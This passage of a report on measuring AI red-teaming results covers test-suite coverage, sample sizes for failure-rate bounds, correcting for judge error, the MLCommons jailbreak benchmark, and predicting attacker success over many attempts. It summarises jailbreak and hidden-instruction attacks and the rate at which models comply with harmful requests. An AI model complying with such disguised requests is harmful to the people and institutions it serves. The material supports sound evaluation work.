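This measure can show what an attack success rate misses. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system, in which a search that kept exploiting what already worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept exploring had a success rate of 40.0% but found 81. In ASPIRE's tests of three defences, the one that reduced the success rate most removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, and none reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

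Finding more kinds of weakness matters because an attacker needs only one. Damianakis and Psounis express this with a small formula. Let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which the system survives the best attacker who uses only techniques from class *c*. If the suite tests a set of classes *S* out of all the classes *C*, then:

smallest *R*(*c*) in *S* ≥ smallest *R*(*c*) in *C*

The suite will therefore make the system look too strong unless *S* includes the class of attacks the system handles worst. The difference can be large. In tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash that they cite, the model survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but only 36% when the testers restricted the attacker to one technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but apparently didn't use it as effectively as it could have.

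Researchers use "coverage" to mean either the share of cells tested or the share in which an attack succeeded. If the bank tests all 24 cells and attacks succeed in nine, its coverage is 100% in the first sense and 37.5% in the second. If the bank then makes repairs and tests all 24 again, and attacks succeed in only three, the second figure falls to 12.5%. A red team wants that figure to be high because it shows how much the team can break, while the bank wants it to be low.

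The number of cells with a successful attack depends on both the attacker and the system, so even a low number may be bad news if the attacker was weak. The number also treats a cell with one lucky success the same as a cell with a hundred easy ones. The bank should report the tests, successes and attack method for every cell, and avoid using the word "coverage" without qualification.

### Neuron coverage

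Some researchers measure coverage inside the model. A neural network contains many simple units, called neurons, each of which outputs a number when the network processes an input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the suite pushes 620 of them over the threshold, that layer's coverage is 62%.

Tracking which neurons the test prompts activate resembles a common practice in software testing, where engineers check that their tests have run every line of a program. It could help a designer spot redundant prompts. If fifty new prompts activate only neurons that earlier prompts already activated, they may add little, and she could run more unusual prompts first.

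Unlike most lines of code, a neuron often has no identifiable job. Harmless text may activate most of a network, so a suite with no attacks might score well on neuron coverage. Two prompts can also activate the same neurons in different patterns and lead to different answers. Lowering the activation threshold also raises the score without any change to the tests. At most, neuron coverage is a way to sort tests that the designer already has other reasons to include. Many companies can't calculate it because they rent a model over the internet and can't see its internal activity.

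### What the list leaves out

No coverage measure based on a map accounts for attacks missing from the map. A designer who forgot about hidden instructions could test the other five techniques fully and still report 100% coverage.

The problem exists inside the cells as well. In CAISI's hijacking tests, the newly developed attacks succeeded far more often than the old ones, but both kinds planted instructions in material the agent would read. Both would have counted as the same technique on the bank's map, so a suite with only the old attacks would have had the same coverage as one with the new ones.

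A written list lets other people look for omissions. The bank's designer can compare her map with the one by Iyer and colleagues, which includes attacks that disrupt a service. Her map has no such harm. This is a real omission, because they cite a published attack that made a model produce 46 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that providers typically charge for. She can add a fifth harm, or leave the matter to the bank's operations team and write the exclusion into the claim. Their map also has a column for attacks through images and other media, which she needs to address because customers can attach photographs to emails. She can reasonably omit their column for attacks on a model's internal workings, because customers can't reach them.

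Nobody could have made these comparisons if the bank had said only that it tested "a wide range of attacks". Empty cells also help, because the designer can ask what an attack in each one would look like. Iyer and colleagues added 106 of their 507 attack types from the security literature or by reasoning about threats. None of the papers they had collected mentioned these 106.

They also tested their taxonomy against an independent survey. Only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers the survey cites were in their collection, but the taxonomy already included the techniques from the other 18 because papers in the collection had cited them. This is encouraging, but the taxonomy and the survey both draw on published research, so their agreement doesn't show whether the taxonomy is missing techniques that criminals have kept secret.

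A list also goes out of date. Iyer and colleagues estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks add something new to their taxonomy, though they warn that the figure is approximate. The bank could measure this for its own map by sorting each month's newly published attacks and counting those that don't fit any row. It should keep a row for unclassified attacks and let its experts spend part of their time trying ideas without consulting the map. If that row starts to fill up, the designer will know that she has to redraw the map and that her earlier percentages were based on a narrower range of attacks than the bank now faces.

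## Calculating how many test goals are needed

The bank claims that its assistant fails on fewer than 1% of the 18,000 refund cases on a list. Running the whole list at ten attempts per case would take 180,000 attempts, so the designer plans to test a random sample of cases and use the results to infer how the assistant would do on the rest. She has to work out how many cases she needs.

The ten attempts at a case only determine whether that case counts as a failure, so all the numbers below are numbers of cases, not attempts.

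### When no case fails

Suppose the assistant would fail on a share *p* of the list. By the same reasoning as for repeated attempts, *n* cases drawn at random all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The designer wants an assistant that is only just bad enough to break her limit to have at most a 5% chance of getting through by luck. She sets (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and takes logarithms:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

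For a limit of 1%, *n* is 298.07, which rounds up to 299. For a limit of 0.1%, it is 2,995. When *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*, because the logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. Likewise, if none of *n* cases fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

The size of the list hardly affects how many cases the designer needs, which would be 299 whether the list held 18,000 or 18 million. But she needs to draw them at random from a generator she has described, which here is the list.

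"95% confidence" means that an assistant at or above the limit would pass this test no more than 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the assistant is below the limit.

A test plan that allows no failures will often reject good assistants. An assistant that fails on 0.5% of the list comfortably meets the bank's claim, but has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 cases. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. If the bank expects its assistant to fail occasionally, it should plan for more cases and allow one or two failures.

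### A limit for every cell

An equal split of the budget puts 100 cases in each of the 24 cells. If the designer draws each cell's cases at random from a stated generator and none of them fails, the upper bound on each cell's failure rate is about 3%.

She could also pool all 2,400 cases and report an upper bound of about 0.12%. The bound is correct for an equal mixture of the cells, but it can hide a bad cell. An assistant that failed 3% of the time on hidden instructions for refunds, and never elsewhere, would have an overall failure rate of only 0.125%.

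To show a rate below 1% in every cell, she needs 24 × 299 = 7,176 cases, again with random draws from each cell's generator and no failures. That is about three times her budget of 2,400, which is enough to show this in only eight cells. She should choose those eight partly by how much harm each could do.

The number rises again if the bank wants to publish 24 separate bounds and be 95% confident that all of them hold together. Each bound has its own 5% risk of being wrong, and the risks add up. If the true rate were 1% in every cell, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one cell passed 299 cases by luck. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 24 and use the result in the formula:

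*n* = ln(0.05/24) / ln(0.99) = 614.3, or 615 cases per cell

The total is then 14,760 cases, drawn at random as before.

The bank can use 299 cases per cell instead of 615 if it will launch only when all 24 cells pass and will otherwise make no claim. If even one cell has a failure rate of 1% or more, that cell has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the whole set has at most a 5% chance too. The bank needs 615 cases per cell if it plans to announce whichever cells pass, because it then has up to 24 chances to make a false claim.

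### Rates too low to show by testing

The head of the fraud department might ask for a failure rate below one in a million on requests for help with large-scale fraud. Under the same formula, this requires about three million cases drawn at random from a stated generator, with no failures, or about 1,250 rounds of 2,400 cases each.

Engineers of safety-critical software ran into this problem long ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that classical statistical methods require excessive testing for software that lives depend on. They also conclude that models that predict reliability from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults can't remove this need.

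Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that combining test results with other evidence, such as the system's structure and the quality of its engineering, raises the reliability a developer can justify, but not by enough. Their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), explains that the 1993 paper grew out of requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/*p* shortcut, demonstrating that would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

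Even if the assistant passed three million tests, the result would apply only to the kinds of attack the test generator produces, and fraudsters may use others. If the bank needs a particular loss to be that rare, it should rely on a control outside the assistant, such as a cap on refunds or a rule that staff approve large ones. Testing can then concentrate on whether that control works.

### When some cases fail

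The zero-failure rule is a special case of the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method, which common statistical software includes. If *x* cases out of *n* fail, the designer's upper bound is the failure rate at which she would see *x* or fewer failures only 5% of the time.

| Failures | Upper bound from 100 cases | Upper bound from 300 cases | Cases needed to support a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 299 |
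| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 773 |

These figures also assume random draws from a stated generator. Under the equal split, the bank has 600 cases for refunds, enough to support the 1% claim if there is at most one failure. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass this test about 88% of the time, compared with 74% for the plan with 299 cases and no failures. The designer has to fix the number of cases beforehand. If she starts with 299 and extends the test to 473 after seeing a failure, a bad assistant is more likely to pass.

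Many evaluations use a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. It relies on a normal approximation, which works well with thousands of results but badly with a handful of failures. If two cases in 100 fail, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, although a negative failure rate is impossible. If none fails, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the assistant could still fail on untested cases.

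Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated results with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The simulated rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, but adversarial testers care most about rates near zero, where these intervals do worse. At a true failure rate of 1%, 100 cases produce no failures 37% of the time. The interval then contains only zero, so it can include the true rate at most 63% of the time.

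Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the results with a stated prior belief about the rate. They consider the exact method too cautious because its intervals are wider than necessary. Their advice is sensible for estimating a rate, but the exact method seems better for showing that a rate is below a safety limit. With no failures in 100 cases, a Wilson upper bound at 95% is about 2.6%. But an assistant that failed 2.7% of the time would pass all 100 cases about 6.5% of the time, more than the 5% the bank promised. A Bayesian bound that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand is 2.9%, almost the same as the exact one.

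### Comparing two versions

Suppose version 1 of the assistant fails on 10% of the abuse cases, and the engineers hope that version 2 fails on 5%. The designer wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size (statisticians call this 80% power). If she draws a separate random set of cases for each version from the same stated generator, the usual formula is:

*n* = (1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)))² / (*a* − *b*)²

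*a* and *b* are the two failure rates, and *m* is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. With failure rates of 10% and 5%, she needs about 435 independent cases per version. With only 100 per version, she would have little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting the improvement.

Comparing two versions takes many more cases when failures are rare. For a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives about 4,700 cases per version. Kaur's figure of about 3,700, mentioned earlier, matches a test that looks only for an improvement, while this formula also allows for the possibility that version 2 is worse. Designers usually want to know about a deterioration, which is a reason to use the larger test.

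The designer can use far fewer cases if she runs the same ones on both versions. Only cases that one version passes and the other fails provide evidence about which is better. Suppose 6% of cases fail only on version 1, 1% fail only on version 2, and 4% fail on both. The failure rates are still 10% and 5%, but she now needs only about 220 cases, each run on both versions. The reduction depends on how much the two versions tend to fail on the same cases. If their failures were unrelated, she would again need about 435.

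### Cases that share a goal

So far each case has been an independent draw, but many adversarial suites are built by writing a small number of goals and then applying every technique to each one.

A suite that tests 24 goals under 11 techniques each has 264 cases, but their results are not independent. If the assistant doesn't recognise one goal as harmful, it may comply under most of the techniques, and if it recognises another very reliably, it may refuse under all of them. Much of the result therefore depends on which 24 goals the designer chose.

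Survey statisticians have a standard way to allow for this, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*

In this formula, *k* is the number of cases that share a goal, and *r* is the correlation between the results of two cases with the same goal. With 11 cases per goal and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4, so the 264 cases give about as much information as 264/4 = 66 independent ones. If the correlation were 1, they would give only as much as 24, because every technique would give the same result for a given goal.

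The bank can avoid most of this loss. If the designer draws 300 cases at random from all 18,000 on the refund list, few of them will share a goal, and the zero-failure rule applies directly. She could also get 300 cases by drawing 50 goals and using all six techniques on each. But at a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.5, so those cases would give only about as much information as 120 independent ones. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.5%, not 1%. For a 1% bound, she would need about 125 goals and 750 cases. Writing more goals is therefore usually a better use of money than applying more techniques to the same ones, unless she wants to know how the techniques differ.

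The loss can be large. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on a collection of school mathematics questions, many of which are variants of the same template. The standard deviation of a model's score from one draw to another was 2.7 percentage points when the test had 100 questions from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it had ten variants of each of ten templates. An ordinary 95% interval calculated from those ten templates contained the true score only about half the time.

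The 0.3 in the bank's example is an assumption, and real correlations vary widely. Qiu's estimate was 0.74 for questions from the same template, but about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. The bank can't infer much about refund attacks from either figure, so the designer should run a small pilot with several techniques per goal and estimate the correlation from the results. She should keep the pilot's goals out of the main test.

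A pilot can work well. Qiu used results from 15 questions to predict how much the concentration on ten templates would increase the standard deviation for other questions. The predicted increase was 3.49 times, and the measured one was 3.52 times. The simple formula predicted only 2.77 times, because it doesn't account for the tester drawing from a limited pool of templates. Widening the intervals by the simple formula still brought their coverage close to 95% when the score was the chance of success in one attempt. This correction worked less well when a question counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The bank's rule is similar, since a case fails if any of ten attempts succeeds, so the bank should treat its corrected intervals as rough.

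Techniques can form clusters too. The bank can treat its six techniques as fixed if it wants to draw conclusions about only those six. If it wants to generalize to all encoding tricks or role-play, it has sampled very few techniques, and testing thousands of goals won't make up for that.

### The MLCommons benchmark

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, released in October 2026, has most of these problems. Maple and colleagues tested eight open models, three with 31 billion parameters or fewer and five larger. They used 264 seeds (undisguised harmful requests), 24 for each of 11 hazards. They sent every seed unchanged to every model, then sent it again in disguised forms. The published results cover 11 attacks.

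The team chose the seeds in several steps:

1. They started with about 12,000 practice prompts from an existing MLCommons safety benchmark and ran them on 12 models.
2. They kept a prompt only if their automated judge had marked the responses of at least two models as unsafe. This was meant to show that the prompt could produce something harmful.
3. They ranked the remaining prompts by the number of models that had responded safely, and kept the top 75 for each hazard. An attack needs some safe behaviour to break down.
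4. Two reviewers picked 24 of the 75, preferring short, direct and clearly hazardous requests that would survive being rewritten in different ways.

This is a reasonable way to find requests that will reveal the effect of an attack, but Maple and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a random draw from each hazard. A judge that flags too many safe responses could also have let some prompts through the second step by mistake.

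The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% when requests were undisguised to 18.65% under attack. MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. The gap varied widely between models. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Those three may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers. Maple and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which explanation is correct.

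The number of seeds also limits what the hazard results can show. For violent crimes, 24 seeds and eight models gave 192 responses to undisguised requests, of which three (1.56%) were unsafe. Under attack the rate was 16.67%, the largest increase for any hazard. For one model and one hazard, there are only 24 responses to undisguised requests, so a single response changes the rate by more than four points. Even if all 24 were safe, the exact upper bound on the unsafe rate would be 11.7%, and that bound assumes the seeds were drawn at random.

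Maple and colleagues don't publish results for individual models by hazard or by type of attack, partly for safety reasons. A table showing which model is weakest on weapons could help malicious users, and published results can't be recalled, so they judged each disclosure by the worst harm it could realistically cause. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across models, but they expect to publish results for each model on child sexual exploitation later, because child-safety experts told them these would help organisations working against it.

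The other part is statistical. On the advice of a member organisation, they decided to publish results this sensitive only with margins of error, and version 1.0 can't supply adequate ones. They attribute this to the small number of seeds and to the judge, which makes more errors than they want and gives only yes-or-no verdicts. A margin calculated from these results would account for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes.

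They describe version 1.0 as a "design study", a first run of the whole process to find out how much uncertainty each part adds and decide what to enlarge next time. It has already shown that the 24 seeds per hazard are the smallest sample in the process and the easiest to increase. The human labels used to check the judge also seemed to vary more with the model that produced the response than with the person labelling it, so the next set of labels should cover more models. Anyone planning a new suite could do a similar trial run on a small scale before spending the full budget.

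The preliminary version, 0.5, used more prompts than version 1.0. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) report in *AILuminate Security* that it tested 39 text models with 1,200 prompts, and that the share of safe responses fell by 19.81 points under attack. The smaller gap in version 1.0 doesn't show that models became safer, because MLCommons had changed the models, prompts, attacks and judge. Goel and colleagues also found that a few attacks had a large effect and others almost none. Since the score counts every attack equally, adding weak attacks makes all the models look better.

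Even a much larger suite may be too small to verify a strict limit. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that tests ordinary hazardous requests without sophisticated attacks. Its official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. The top grade, "Excellent", allows at most 0.1% of responses to break the rules. For a single hazard, 1,000 random prompts with no failures would support an upper bound of only 0.3%. Over all 12,000 prompts, a model with 12 violations would earn the top grade, but the exact upper bound would be about 0.16%. The grade describes the observed rate and doesn't guarantee that the underlying rate is below 0.1%.

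### When the judge makes mistakes

Every calculation above treats the judge's verdicts as correct. Ghosh and colleagues thought judge error was the largest source of uncertainty in their benchmark and could be large enough to leave a model's grade in doubt. On a human-labelled set, the judge in version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark missed 16.4% of the violating responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

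If the error rates are known, there is a standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI judges. Let *s* be the share of violating responses that the judge catches and *c* the share of safe responses that it correctly clears. The responses it flags are a mixture of true violations and false alarms:

flagged share = *s* × true share + (1 − *c*) × (1 − true share)

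Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

For example, suppose the bank's judge flags 12% of the responses on fraud. In a check against human labels, it caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses. The corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 8.2%.

Maple and colleagues don't apply this correction, but anyone can put their published figures into the formula. For the rate under attack, the flagged share is 0.1865, *s* is 0.836 and *c* is 0.621:

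(0.1865 + 0.621 − 1) / (0.836 + 0.621 − 1) = −0.42

A true rate of −42% is impossible, so the error rates from the labelled set can't hold for the benchmark's whole mix of responses. If the judge flagged 37.9% of all safe responses, it would flag 37.9% of the responses from a perfectly safe model, but it flagged only 18.65% of responses in the whole benchmark.

One likely explanation is that the labelled set contained responses that were harder to judge. A judge will rarely misclassify a flat refusal but may often misclassify a half-refusal inside a story. If the benchmark contained more flat refusals than the labelled set did, the judge would raise fewer false alarms on the benchmark. The labelled set's 859 responses also came from only 15 seeds, so the design effect applies to the judge's error rates as well. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on whether each was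 unsafe, but only one person labelled each of the rest.

The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the 18.65%, and the true rate could be higher or lower. MLCommons grades each model against a reference model scored by the same judge, which should cancel some of the error. But Maple and colleagues warn that the error may differ between models and attacks, and those differences won't cancel.

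Some researchers replace a negative result with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments made similar points, and set the estimate to zero whenever the flagged share was below the judge's false-alarm rate. A small negative number can arise by chance, and zero may then be a fair estimate. Replacing −42% with zero would hide a clear warning about the error rates and amount to claiming that no attack had succeeded.

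*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies two further dangers. When *s* + *c* − 1 is close to zero, the judge is barely better than chance, and small errors in its measured accuracy cause large changes in the corrected rate. Reusing one set of error rates for several models also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all of them. The bank should therefore label a new random sample of responses from each version of its assistant, taken from the test it wants to correct.

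Missed violations also weaken the zero-failure rule. If the bank's judge missed 16.4% of the failures, 299 random cases with nothing flagged would support an upper bound of 1.2%, and the bank would need 357 cases to get back to 1%. If the judge caught only one failure in five, the bank would need about 1,500 cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in AI agents handling transactions, and concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

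The bank can avoid much of this trouble with refunds, because its payment records show whether the assistant issued one, and staff can check each payment against the written rules. Abusive replies and help with fraud need a judge. For these, people should read every response the judge flags, which removes most of the false alarms, and a random sample of those it passes. The zero-failure rule applies to that sample too. If the readers find no violations in a sample of 299, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the responses the judge passed are violations.

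## Allowing for attackers who try many times

The bank's claim allows ten attempts per case, but a fraudster might make hundreds. The designer can't predict how well the fraudster would do from the average success rate per attempt, because that average doesn't show how success varies between goals.

### One average, very different risks

The earlier example of ten goals compared two extremes. This table compares the two extremes and two cases in between, all with an average success rate of 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the share of goals achieved ranges from 63% down to 1%.

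| Success rate per attempt | Goals achieved in 1 attempt | In 10 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Below 0.7% for half the goals, higher for the rest | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Below 0.01% for about half the goals, much higher for a few | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% |
| 100% for one goal in 100, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Putting the average into the formula for repeated attempts gives the top row, which is the worst case for that average.

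Progress slows in the middle rows because attackers achieve the easy goals in the first attempts, so mostly hard ones remain. For any single goal, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by the same percentage with each new attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows why the average of this chance over many goals can shrink much more slowly. It also finds the spread of success rates needed for this in leading models' responses to 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

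With one attempt per goal, the designer can't tell whether every goal has a 1% chance of success per attempt or 1% of goals succeed every time. A few repeats will help. If single attempts at 1,000 goals produce ten successes, she can try those ten goals 20 more times each. She should expect about two more successes in the first case and 200 in the second.

A first round with no successes can also be misleading. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model, and none succeeded on the first attempt. When they sampled 100 responses to each request, an AI judge that scored the content counted 25 of the 50 requests as successes.

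The judge's mistakes also build up. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly count 63% of goals as achieved after 100 attempts. This is another reason for people to read every response the judge flags.

### More goals or more attempts

To estimate the average success rate per attempt, the designer has to allow for differences between goals and for chance differences between attempts at the same goal. Let *B* be the variance of the success rate between goals and *W* the average variance between attempts at one goal. With *n* randomly chosen goals and *k* attempts at each:

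variance of the estimated average = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*n* × *k*)

More attempts per goal reduce only the second term, while more goals reduce both. Suppose the average success rate is 5% and the correlation between attempts at the same goal is 0.6. *B* is then 0.0285 and *W* is 0.019. With 6,000 attempts in total, the standard deviation of the estimate is:

- 0.3 percentage points with one attempt at each of 6,000 goals
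- 0.7 points with ten attempts at each of 600 goals
- 2.2 points with 100 attempts at each of 60 goals

The 0.6 is an assumption, but it isn't extreme. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs on programming tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on a general-knowledge test to differences between questions, so its method adds questions first.

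New goals cost money, however, because someone has to write and check them. The best number of attempts per goal is:

*k* = √((cost of a goal / cost of an attempt) × (*W*/*B*))

If a new goal costs as much as 40 attempts, the example gives *k* = √(40 × 0.019/0.0285), or about five.

This calculation is for the average success rate per attempt. The bank's claim is about success within ten attempts, so every case needs up to ten attempts, whatever the formula gives. The designer also needs repeated attempts if she wants to know how the chance of success grows as an attacker keeps trying.

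### How far to trust a single run

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model changes its response to the same request. Larsen sent 876 undisguised harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, at four levels of output randomness. An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received responses with different labels.

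For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label from all 20 runs for 92.5% of requests. The majority of three runs matched it for 95.1%, and the majority of ten for 97.8%. With the level of randomness held fixed, a single run matched the majority of five runs for 98.7% of requests at the lowest level and 90.3% at the highest.

These percentages come from one small, older model, and the other three models in the study were also small. Larger models may be more or less stable, and disguised attacks may behave differently from plain requests. The judge also caused some of the variation. For one model, it gave inconsistent labels to nine of the 154 requests that had produced five identical responses.

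The majority label is also the wrong measure when an attacker can keep trying. If an assistant refuses a request 19 times and complies once, the majority label is a refusal, and most single runs will give the same result. But the attacker can expect to succeed about once in every 20 tries. Three runs may be enough to establish the assistant's usual response, but they often miss occasional compliance.

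Larsen found at least one full compliance in 454 combinations of request and model, or 13% of the total. For these combinations, the median expected number of tries to get full compliance was two. That is alarming, but it describes only the combinations where an attack succeeded, and 20 runs would miss most requests that succeed once in 100 tries.

Stability also depended heavily on the subject of the request. For 89% of the copyright requests to Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable. The bank should therefore estimate *B* and *W* separately for each class of harm.

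### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the spread of success rates to predict the results of many attempts from a smaller number. Their method, SABER, has three steps:

1. Make *n* attempts at every goal, such as 100, and count the successes.
2. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe how the success rate varies between goals. The fit uses the counts, so a goal with no successes in 100 attempts can still have a small chance of success.
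3. Use α, one of the curve's two parameters, to predict the share of goals that would remain unachieved after *N* attempts:

share unachieved after *N* = share unachieved after *n* × (*n*/*N*)^α

For example, suppose an attacker achieves 60% of the goals with 100 attempts and α is 0.3. The share still unachieved after 1,000 attempts is 40% × (100/1,000)^0.3, or about 20%, so the predicted success rate is about 80%. A small α means that many goals have success rates near zero, so extra attempts achieve few of them.

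Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench goals, with three kinds of attack, two models and two judges, which made 12 set-ups. They ran 10,000 attempts at every goal in each set-up to find the true success rates. Then they drew 100 of those attempts per goal and predicted success within 1,000. For comparison, they also put each goal's observed success rate into the simple formula for repeated attempts. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini:

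| Attack | Judge | Observed within 1,000 attempts | SABER | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model adds text to the request | HarmBench | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Trained model adds text to the request | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.2% | 70.0% | 58.9% |
| Random changes to letters | HarmBench | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Random changes to letters | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| AI rewrites the request | HarmBench | almost 100% | 99.7% | 97.5% |
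| AI rewrites the request | GPT-4.1-mini | 98.4% | 97.9% | 90.3% |

Over all 12 set-ups, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple formula. The simple formula does badly because, if a goal had no successes in 100 attempts, it puts the chance of success in the next 900 at zero.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. As scored by the HarmBench judge, random changes to letters succeeded less often than the trained model's additions on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth.

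SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the 12 set-ups, by about six points in the worst case. Predictions that are too low are dangerous in a safety test because they make a system look safer than it is. The beta distribution also failed a statistical check in two set-ups and was a marginal fit in a third. It implies that enough attempts will achieve any goal. Feng and colleagues offer a version that allows for impossible goals, but 100 attempts are too few to distinguish an impossible goal from one that is achieved once in 10,000 tries.

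The method also suits weak systems better than strong ones. In these tests, 1,000 attempts achieved between 72% and 100% of the goals, so an average error of 1.66 points was small. The bank wants to show that its assistant fails on fewer than 1% of refund cases, and the same error would exceed that limit. If no attempt succeeds, SABER has no spread of success rates to estimate.

When SABER is suitable, it doesn't need many attempts per goal. In real data with about 800 attempts in total, the average error was 3.0 points with ten attempts at each of 80 goals, about 3.4 with five at each of 159, and 3.5 with 20 at each of 40. The number of attempts can also vary between goals. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit the same kind of distribution but allocate more attempts to harder problems. The designer could do the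 same by moving attempts from goals where attacks succeed easily to those where none has succeeded yet.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a large deployment

A widely used assistant also receives huge numbers of different prompts, and one of them may be far more dangerous than anything in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record. Their method works as follows:

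1. For each test prompt, estimate its elicitation probability *p*, the chance that it produces the harmful output.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line. The theory predicts a roughly straight line for many kinds of distribution.
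4. Extend the line to a share of one in *n*. The score there gives the forecast for the worst of *n* prompts.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of *p* by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 works once in 10,000 tries, and the worst in 1,000 works once in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of *p* goes from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives −2.25, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should work about once in 180 tries. Repeating the calculation, the worst in 100,000 should work about once in 49.

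In their main test, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For two Claude models and their base models, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when projecting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

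The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. A line through ten points is very sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test.

The main test also measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in other words. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole responses and searched them for a key term. Forecasts in that test were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. When the worst prompt's probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

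None of these tests used a real deployment. Jones and colleagues made projections for prompt sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, but widely used models receive billions of prompts.

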